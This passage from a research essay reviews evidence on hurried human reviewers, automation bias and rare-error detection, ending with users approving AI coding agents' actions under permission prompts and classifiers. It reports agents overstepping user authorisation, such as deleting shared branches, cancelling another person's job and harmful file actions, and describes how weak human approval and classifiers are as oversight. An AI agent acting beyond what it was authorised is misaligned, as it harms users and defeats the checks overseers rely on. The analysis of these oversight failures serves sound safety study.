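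The legal test also changed. The Department of Justice told members to stop re-examining the facts from scratch and to overturn a judge's findings only if they were clearly wrong, which by itself would reduce the number of successful appeals. This can't explain the start of the shift, because the new rules took effect in late September 2002, and unexplained rulings had already jumped from 9% of decisions in February to 38% in March. But the figures don't separate the effect of having less time from the effect of fearing job loss, so they are weaker evidence about time than the patent study. In 2006 the Department of Justice maintained that every appeal received the time it needed and that the quality of review had not changed.

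One decision suggests what a quick review could miss. An immigration judge ordered the deportation of Prakong Phunta Thanthima, a Thai seamstress, because she had missed a hearing. She was one of 72 people whom the immigration service had described as slaves in a California sweatshop. The court had sent the notice to the sweatshop, which had already closed, although the immigration service had her correct address on file. One of the two members who signed more than 50 decisions in a day upheld the order in two paragraphs, reasoning that she should have given the court her address too. A slower reviewer might have applied the same strict rule, but would have had time to see that the original notice left out the court's address.

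Many of those who lost appealed to the federal courts. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and much of the West, expected its immigration cases to nearly triple in 2002. It began automatically suspending all deportation orders while appeals were pending, which offset much of the time the reform was meant to save. In Texas and neighbouring states, Justice Department lawyers asked the appeals court for more time to answer the new cases, and the judges refused.

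### Appeals judges flooded with unrelated cases

The surge gave Huang a better experiment than the reform did. Most of the new cases went to two federal appeals courts, the Second and Ninth Circuits. Their caseloads rose by more than 40%, while those of the other circuits changed comparatively little. Huang ignored the immigration cases and looked at ordinary civil appeals, such as contract and copyright disputes. There was no reason to expect the deportation drive to make these appeals stronger or weaker, so any change in their outcomes probably came from the heavier caseloads.

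Three years into the surge, the Second and Ninth Circuits were overturning trial judges in about four fewer civil appeals per hundred. Their earlier rates were about 10% and 13%, so the share of appeals that succeeded fell by roughly a third. Courts without a surge showed no similar decline. The result held when Huang excluded people without lawyers and cases involving the federal government, whose lawyers were busy with the surge.

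An earlier episode supports the same reading. By 1998, five of the Second Circuit's 13 judgeships were vacant. Reversals dropped as the vacancies built up and recovered once new judges arrived. Politics can't easily explain both the drop and the recovery, because the departures and the appointments each increased the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents.

The data don't show which appeals deserved to succeed. Huang points out that deferring more may be sensible for an overloaded court, because an appeals judge's main advantage over a trial judge is more time to think, and an overloaded court has less of it. The same reasoning applies to people reviewing software's decisions. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases, and a reviewer with one minute per case catches 18% of the errors but also rejects 10% of the correct proposals. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes nine mistakes and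 creates 95. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the reviewer would do better to approve everything. The institution then gains nothing from the review, and shouldn't tell the people affected that someone has checked their cases.

### Reminders that doctors dismiss

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues examined records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City between 2010 and mid-2013. Software gave the clinicians nearly 1.3 million reminders, for instance to offer a vaccine or order a diabetes test, and more than 300,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

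Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with each additional reminder associated with a 30% lower relative likelihood of acceptance. If a clinician with three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, one with five would accept about 10%. The second clinician would therefore accept fewer in total, about 0.5 per visit instead of 0.6. On these figures, the number accepted peaks at roughly three reminders per visit, about what the typical clinician already received.

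Acceptance was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. After a clinician had dismissed a reminder once, later copies were dismissed 88% of the time. Yet familiarity alone did not seem to reduce acceptance. Of six newly introduced reminders, only the one for flu vaccination had acceptance that peaked early and then declined, and by late in the season patients had often already received the vaccine elsewhere.

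Ancker and colleagues found no effect from the number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year. This is only weak evidence against the idea that workload harms review, because annual totals are a poor measure of haste. A full-time doctor may see twice as many patients as a part-time colleague and spend just as long with each. The records contained no direct measure of time pressure.

The study also compares different clinicians, so it can't establish cause as firmly as the patent study. Those who received many reminders may have had sicker patients, although the analysis partly adjusts for this. Nobody checked which reminders were worth following, so some may have been ignored for good reason, such as a fifth prompt about a test the patient has refused.

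An intervention would be better evidence, and Ancker and colleagues cite one from a children's hospital. After the hospital switched off irrelevant drug warnings, the share of warnings that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. Some of that fall would have happened even if pharmacists had reviewed the remaining warnings exactly as before, because the hospital had removed the warnings that most deserved an override.

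More recent reviews find similar problems without repeating the study. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites research in UK hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10, though part of the research relied on nurses' own reports. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) covers 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. In some hospitals, staff ignored alarms or deliberately disabled them.

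### Which way hurried reviewers err

| Reviewer | What the reviewer receives | Quickest answer | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiner | An application | Grant it, with almost no written reasons | Grants rose by 10 to 19 points |
| Immigration board member | A judge's ruling | Uphold it without an opinion | Immigrants' wins fell from one in four to one in ten |
| Federal appeals court | A trial judge's ruling | Uphold it, which usually takes less research and writing | Reversals fell by about 4 points |
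| Primary care clinician | A reminder from software | Dismiss it | Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit |

In all four settings, reviewers under pressure moved towards the answer that took the least work. For the examiners, board members and judges, that meant accepting what was put before them, so they might simply have been deferring. The clinicians help to separate the two explanations because their quickest answer was to reject the machine's reminders, and they did so more often as the number of reminders grew. If haste made people defer to any proposal, the clinicians should have accepted reminders more often.

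Other factors confound this test. Many reminders were probably useless, and they interrupted doctors who already had a plan for the visit. For the other reviewers, the law favors approval, as the paperwork does. An examiner has to grant an application unless there is a stated reason to refuse it, and someone who appeals a ruling generally has to show what was wrong with it. A reviewer who runs out of time before finding a fault may therefore be following the rules by approving the proposal.

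The work a decision creates later in the case also has to be counted. A hurried patent examiner could quickly write a vague rejection, but Frakes and Wasserman note that a notice of allowance would still take less time. The applicant would then respond to the rejection, sending the file back to the examiner. Upholding a deportation without an opinion also created more work, but much of it fell on the courts and the government's lawyers.

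This suggests that whether reviewers of machine proposals wrongly approve or wrongly deny depends heavily on how the institution sets up the two answers. Cigna's doctors received ready-made denials. If they had received ready-made approvals and had to give reasons for a denial, they would probably have approved too many claims. An institution can roughly predict whom haste will harm by timing how long each answer takes to enter.

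A rule can also make the quick answer the default. The Board of Immigration Appeals received nearly 100,000 appeals in the year to September 2025 and had 15 members, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. That is about 27 appeals per member per working day, or 18 minutes for each if one member decides alone. *Dismissing Immigration Court Appeals* (Law & Inequality, 2026) describes a rule that would require the board to dismiss an appeal unless a majority of its members voted to consider it. A federal court struck down key parts of the rule in March 2026.

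## Laboratory experiments on rare errors, machine advice and accountability

Experimenters choose which cases are wrong, so they can measure the detection rate directly. Almost nobody could do that in the patent offices, courts and clinics. Experimenters can also change one condition at a time. But most of their participants stay for an hour or two and will never meet anyone harmed by a mistake.

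### Fewer targets, more misses

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered pictures, somewhat like luggage X-rays, for particular objects. Searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In human review of automated decisions, prevalence corresponds to *p*, the share of proposals that are wrong.

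In 1,000 pictures, the searchers would have missed 35 of 500 targets when targets were common and three of ten when they were rare. If they had stayed as careful as before, they would have missed fewer than one of the ten. In the model of a self-interested reviewer, reduced checking could cancel the whole benefit of a more accurate machine. Here it cancelled only a small part, but the searchers still missed about four times as many rare targets as they would have with steady attention.

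One explanation for missed rare targets is that people who keep answering "no" begin to stop searching too early. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected instead that people often saw the target but had already answered "no". They had 20 young adults look for tools among toys, clothes, birds and fruit on 1,400 screens, and gave half of the participants a key that reversed their previous answer.

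| Screens with a tool | Tools missed without the key | Tools missed with the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before corrections, the group with the correction key had missed 27% of the rarest tools, about as many as the other group. Many of the misses were therefore mistaken keypresses. An undo button might help reviewers who look at the evidence and then click too fast, but it wouldn't help Cigna's doctors, who never saw a file. Each group had only ten people. Fleck and Mitroff also doubt that such slips explain radiologists' mistakes, since radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

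Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to drifting attention instead. They tested 60 people with targets on either 10% or 50% of screens. An undo button wouldn't help someone who wasn't paying attention when the target appeared.

The overall error rate can also hide how often reviewers miss particular kinds of error. In data from a baggage-screening game, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. A reviewer who regularly catches wrong dates may similarly overlook the one applicant in a thousand to whom the rule doesn't apply.

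### Attempts to make people find rare targets

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list a series of failed attempts to eliminate the low-prevalence effect. Forcing people to wait before answering didn't eliminate it, and neither did showing them which parts of the screen they hadn't looked at. Filming people improved their detection overall but didn't narrow the gap between rare and common targets. Experiments with a second searcher gave conflicting results.

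The forced delay matters for sign-off because a minimum review time is an obvious rule for an employer to impose. A reviewer who has to wait ten seconds before approving a decision may not use that time to check it.

In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared on 10% of 250 ordinary screens. Adding 50 screens with a known target, followed by feedback, made the students better at finding the ordinary targets without noticeably increasing false alarms. They also spent about 3.0 seconds on screens without a target, instead of 2.8.

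This supports the prediction that planted errors can keep people checking, but the experiment used many of them. One screen in six was a plant, and there were twice as many plants as real targets. A claims office that copied this ratio would use about a sixth of its review capacity on invented cases. In the model, one plant in fifty was enough because reviewers were assumed to receive a substantial bonus for catching each one.

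Planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. When the students searched for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone. Planting misspelled names in a queue probably wouldn't teach reviewers to notice a missing medical record.

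Other results are less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of frequent targets in an earlier experiment also increased false alarms, which in an office would mean rejecting correct proposals. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better at catching cancers than having two people screen each image.

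### Test cases slipped into a hospital's normal work

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested the effect of rarity on specialists at work. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, under invented names, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. Half showed cancers. They added so few that cancer was still present in only about 1% of cases. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 images in a single session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

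The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% in the study session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, so at least some of the missed cancers were detectable. False alarms were somewhat less common in normal work (20% against 27%), but that difference could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the study session the radiologists knew that somebody would score every answer, so in terms of the model, *q*, the chance that a missed error comes to light, had risen along with *p*. Evans and colleagues reasonably argue that motivation should have been higher when the patients seemed real, but experts may also take unusual care when they know that colleagues will compare the results. The student experiments make rarity the likelier explanation, because the students knew throughout that they were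 being tested and still missed more of the rare targets.

An earlier laboratory study with radiologists found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy, but the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The study measured how well readers could tell sick patients from healthy ones, and that ability can stay the same while readers report fewer problems. A later analysis of its data suggested that readers became less willing to call an image suspicious when disease was rare.

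### Students who followed an aid they did not fully trust

Searchers in these experiments had no machine advice. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic test of what happens when people do, and Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point.

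Half the students also had an automated aid, which announced these events and indicated which button to press. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 for students without it. These are omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the machine hasn't flagged it. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Almost a quarter of them followed all six.

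Students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events, about 89 compared with 84 for those without it. A manager who judged the aid by overall accuracy would keep it, perhaps rightly. But the students did badly at catching the aid's mistakes, which was their role.

On average, the students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They followed it anyway, although checking a gauge took only a glance, so blind trust can't be the whole explanation. They had little to lose from a mistake, and the joystick needed their constant attention. In the model, a low penalty *F* and a high value *w* on the reviewer's time would produce the same behaviour. Belief also made some difference, since students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors.

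### Doctors and wrong suggestions

Radiologists have much more training than those students, but *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that this training doesn't fully protect them. In the experiment, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

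In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans on which AI had sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. The table shows how often readers graded mammograms correctly and how often they called falsely marked brain scans unremarkable.

| Readers' experience | Mammogram correct, AI right | Mammogram correct, AI wrong | Scan called unremarkable, no AI | Scan called unremarkable, false AI alarm |
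|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but their results differ on whether it can eliminate the problem. The aneurysm study based each percentage on only 30 readings, so it is weak evidence that wrong advice doesn't affect experts. Dratsch and colleagues compared performance with correct suggestions to performance with wrong ones, but not to performance without suggestions, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) also points out that their AI was simulated and had a high error rate. I would expect a 30% error rate to make people suspicious, so it is more striking that so many followed the advice.

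In a newer experiment, reported in *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers worked first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), the final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The typical reader detected 71% of these alone and 39% with the AI.

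On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' eye movements changed little, even though their detection rate fell by almost half. They fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and held it for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. An auditor with only time stamps would probably not have noticed any change.

False alarms from the AI did less harm. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, up from 21% when they worked alone. The AI's prompts came with scores, and a low score may have reassured readers about something they would otherwise have reported. The study used only ten readers and an unusually difficult set of cases, so these percentages don't predict results in a real clinic. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support than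 without it. The two results are compatible, because a tool can raise average accuracy while making people worse at finding the cases it misses.

Wrong advice can also change a doctor's treatment decision even when the doctor reads the image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gave trainee radiologists wrong risk estimates from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Even when the trainees had graded the image correctly, they changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the wrong estimate in 19.4% of cases. The opposite combination, a wrong grade with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. This is a problem for human sign-off because these trainees had done the check and still approved the wrong action.

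### A deadline makes people lean further towards the machine

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) directly varied time pressure, which in the model limits the minutes a reviewer can spend on each case. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a working AI system. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

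The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. In about 7% of all AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side after seeing its wrong prediction. The rate among wrong predictions must be higher, because the 7% is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including those for which the AI was right.

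Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. A 7% rate across 560 assisted estimates is only about 20 reversals in each time condition, so the study could easily have missed a modest increase.

The researchers also modelled each final answer as a mixture of the expert's own estimate and the AI's:

final estimate = (1 − *ω*) × own estimate + *ω* × AI estimate

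Experts gave the AI's prediction nearly as much weight as their own judgement, and that weight increased under time pressure. If an expert correctly estimates 20% and the AI estimates 40%, equal weights give a final answer of 30%, which is on the wrong side of the threshold. The expert then reaches the AI's conclusion despite moving only halfway towards its estimate.

The AI improved accuracy overall and offset some of the harm from hurrying. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier experiments on deadlines conflict. In some, people relied more on automation when time was short, and in others they relied on it less, so it is unsafe to assume that haste always leads to deference.

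### Accountable for what?

If people fail to check because mistakes don't affect them, making them answer for mistakes should help. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick again used the simulated flight task, but told some students they would have to justify their performance. Those held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other parts of the task did not reduce these errors.

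This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. Holding reviewers accountable for accuracy raises *qF*, the penalty they expect for a missed error, while holding them accountable for something else draws their attention away from checking. Cigna, with its monthly scorecard, and Bank of America, with its hourly targets, held employees accountable for their pace. This evidence suggests that an institution can hold its reviewers strictly accountable without getting any extra checking from them.

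A smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, supports the same conclusion. In it, 52 students tried to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but that difference disappeared among those whom the researchers had made accountable.

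Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on some pilots in a flight simulator and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not it had been imposed on them, were more likely to cross-check the automation and made fewer errors. Perhaps professionals already feel responsible, so an experimenter's instructions add little. Careful pilots may also be more likely to feel accountable, in which case an employer couldn't produce the same behaviour by telling people to feel that way.

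In a thesis on accountability, Wilkins remarks on how little research covers people who work with machines. The experiments also leave out a problem that reviewers face at work. A student whom a researcher will question afterwards knows it will happen, but a claims doctor whose errors rarely come back can be accountable on paper and still have a *q* close to zero.

Money has had weaker effects, though the amounts offered seem to have been small. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures, supposedly produced by an AI, from companies' emissions reports. Half could earn a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference. The bonus was worth only about 7.5 pence to an average participant, so the result is weak evidence of what a serious penalty or reward would do. *Graded prioritisation of targets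 in search* (2023) found that higher rewards for some targets did help people find rare ones, although rarity had a stronger influence than reward.

### Warnings, explanations and the effort of saying no

In a second experiment for NASA, Skitka tested 144 students, working alone or in pairs, with an automated aid that gave six wrong instructions. Students who were told they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the wrong ones. Those told they must verify them followed 3.31, and those taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59.

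Only the training about errors produced a clear improvement, and students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Neither displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction nor adding a second crew member had a measurable effect. None of the measures reduced omission errors. Telling students that they must verify is the measure closest to what many institutions rely on, a line in the manual that tells staff to review each case properly.

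A machine that points to its evidence could help reviewers find errors faster, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer can slow them down. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify. This suggests that an explanation helps if it makes checking easier, for example by directing the reviewer to the right page, and may do harm if it only makes the answer sound more convincing.

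Experiments with current language models have been inconclusive. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased answers removed much of that gain, and additional step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

The effort of disagreeing, *k* in the model, had a small effect in the emissions experiment. Some workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall. Making rejection harder can prevent careless objections as well as useful ones, and which effect matters more depends on how often the machine is wrong.

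The type of mistake mattered far more than any of these conditions. Workers caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table. They caught 31% of the mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules, which an extra form field or a bonus won't teach a reviewer who doesn't know them.

The evidence on first impressions also conflicts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research showing that early experience with a system strongly affects how people use it later. But Beck and colleagues found that workers who saw three wrong suggestions at the start were no better at catching later errors than workers who saw three right ones. General attitudes to AI made more difference, with sceptical people catching more errors than people who liked it.

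### Whether paid professionals would behave the same way

Reviewers may do worse in these experiments than in real work because they have less at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task and earn more by finishing quickly. Studies that gave experts a task from their own job found much weaker bias or none. The NHS readers are a serious exception, since they were experts reading mammograms and still found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed.

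Evidence from actual consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which some doctors received help from a chatbot before seeing a patient. Their clinical notes were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors without it, so the doctors who had help don't appear to have copied the chatbot's assessments. But the researchers did not plant wrong advice, so the trial can't show how much of it the doctors would have caught.

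Other features of the laboratory probably make reviewers look better than they are. Participants know that somebody will mark their answers, sessions are too short to reproduce months of routine, and errors are far more common than most institutions would tolerate. In the emissions experiment, four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong. Few of these tasks closely resemble sign-off, although one experiment had 1,053 people approve the actions of AI agents. Airports come closer to testing reviewers continuously by projecting images of weapons into real luggage scans, and the hospital study showed that researchers can do something similar with patients' images without the radiologists noticing.

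## People approving the actions of AI agents: usage data, a controlled test and interviews

Many software developers now approve proposals from AI agents dozens of times a day. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an agent plans a step, acts, observes the result and starts again. An agent asked to fix a bug might read the code, edit a file, run the tests and keep editing until they pass.

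Developers who approve an agent's actions often have more to lose than Cigna's doctors did. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, the developer may lose their own work and will probably find out. In the model of the self-interested reviewer, that makes the chance of exposure (*q*) and the penalty (*F*) fairly high. So if developers rubber-stamp too, it can't be only because the mistakes hurt someone else.

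### What a permission prompt shows

The best-documented example is Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. According to the company's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent in manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or connect to the network. The user sees the proposed action and approves or refuses it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of agent actions that deserve refusal, adapted from the company's log of incidents. One user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a software project. The agent tried to delete a set of branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name,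 which could have belonged to someone else. Both commands look normal on the screen, so the user has to know what they will affect to catch the mistake.

Some approval prompts make it very hard to tell what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever instructions the file contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products whose prompts ask whether to allow an action without giving any context. A series of harmless steps can also add up to something the user would have refused. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden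 Workflow* (2026) addresses this by showing reviewers the cumulative consequences of an agent's actions.

### Users approve nearly all commands but reject many plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also reduced the number of prompts they see by writing a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Anthropic says that 5% allow every shell command, and another 43% let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule also permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. If both figures are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that broad.

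62% of users had switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. The 97% figure therefore leaves out many of the people who were least interested in checking.

Most of the approvals were probably right. Anthropic says most prompts are likely to concern safe, routine commands. If 10% of the proposed actions had been bad, users who refused only 3% could have caught at most 30% of the bad ones. But seriously bad actions seem to be rare. When Anthropic wanted real examples of its agent overstepping what a user had authorised, it collected only 52 from its employees' sessions.

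Approving without reading can be sensible. In the earlier model, with time measured in seconds and *τ* set to 5, a few seconds of reading reveal most problems. Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful and the user always bears the harm. A user who would lose an hour's work to a harmful command has an expected loss of 3.6 seconds per command without reading, and does best not to read at all. A user who would lose an eight-hour day does best to read each command for almost nine seconds. The right amount of reading depends on how much damage a command could do, which the prompt often doesn't show.

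Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic takes this to mean that people scrutinise plans more closely than commands. They probably do, but plans may also be wrong more often. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, 65% said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while only 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Plans are written in ordinary language, so users can see a misunderstanding before the agent has built anything on it.

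Rejecting a plan can also get the developer a better one, whereas refusing a command mostly just interrupts the work. In the interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), developers described going through several drafts of a plan with the agent, partly to avoid reviewing and repairing code later. Some of the 39% are therefore likely to be requests for a better draft, which are not evidence of how often users would notice a dangerous step. The agent may also fail to follow a sound plan.

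### One dangerous command per tester

Usage data can't give a detection rate, so Anthropic also planted errors. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

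The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, a second model that decides whether to block an action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused six that it allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
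|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little protection as a second check on the classifier. They refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped just six more commands than the classifier alone.

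Testers also detected dangerous commands less often in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of them early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts, so by then the testers may hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones. The decline resembles the fatigue curve that Turan assumed for simulated reviewers.

Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Rarity probably can't either, since people in the visual search experiments still found most of the rare targets. It seems more likely that many testers never read the commands with danger in mind, didn't understand them, or didn't think they mattered.

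The decline is less certain than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between people who saw it early and different people who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't say that it randomised the timing or the length of the sessions. The people who reached 50 prompts may have had longer tasks or been quicker to approve things from the start. If the decline is real, it could come from tiredness, or from testers learning to expect no danger after 50 harmless prompts. A break would help with tiredness but probably wouldn't change what testers had learned to expect.

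The test environment is a bigger problem, because the testers weren't working in their own code or on real projects and so had little to lose. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they were more likely to grant one in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers may have made the same judgement. A developer connected to a live customer database might well catch more than 13.6%.

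Anthropic also had a reason to welcome a low figure, because it published the test to explain why the classifier would replace most prompts by default. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the rate at which testers refused safe ones. However, Anthropic disclosed that the classifier missed 17% of the 52 real cases of overstepping in an earlier evaluation, and wrote that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for anyone who checked every action carefully.

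The company also had a model grade real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. This partly answers the objection about the test environment, but developers choose which mode to use. Those who work on live systems may prefer manual approval because mistakes there do more damage, and that alone could produce such a gap.

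### Independent evidence is more mixed

Nobody appears to have repeated the 1,053-person test. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), accepted that people who must constantly approve actions will not do it safely. He also noted that the classifier would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting attacks.

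People did much better in the study that comes closest to an outside check. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately did at least as well as an automated reviewer, blocking about 60% of those seven compared with about 54%.

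Yan's conditions were much easier than Anthropic's. Participants reviewed only 18 actions, and well over a third were out of bounds. The actions involved spending money, sending messages, deleting things or reading private information, and their consequences are easier to grasp than those of a shell command. Participants had also just judged examples of each kind. Catching 60% under those conditions is compatible with catching 14% under Anthropic's. People still approved 40% of the out-of-bounds actions, which is remarkable, though some may have liked what the agent proposed.

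Another group in the same experiment could set rules in advance for these four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet blocked only about 40% of the excess actions. So fewer prompts did not make people more careful, although the reduction may be too small to ease the burden of reviewing them.

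*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people in public software projects who had each reviewed at least ten code submissions from AI agents. They approved the code in 30% of their earlier reviews and 37% of their later ones. Comments also fell, from about 1.0 per review in the tenth of reviews where reviewers had the least experience to 0.8 in the tenth where they had the most. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient across the board.

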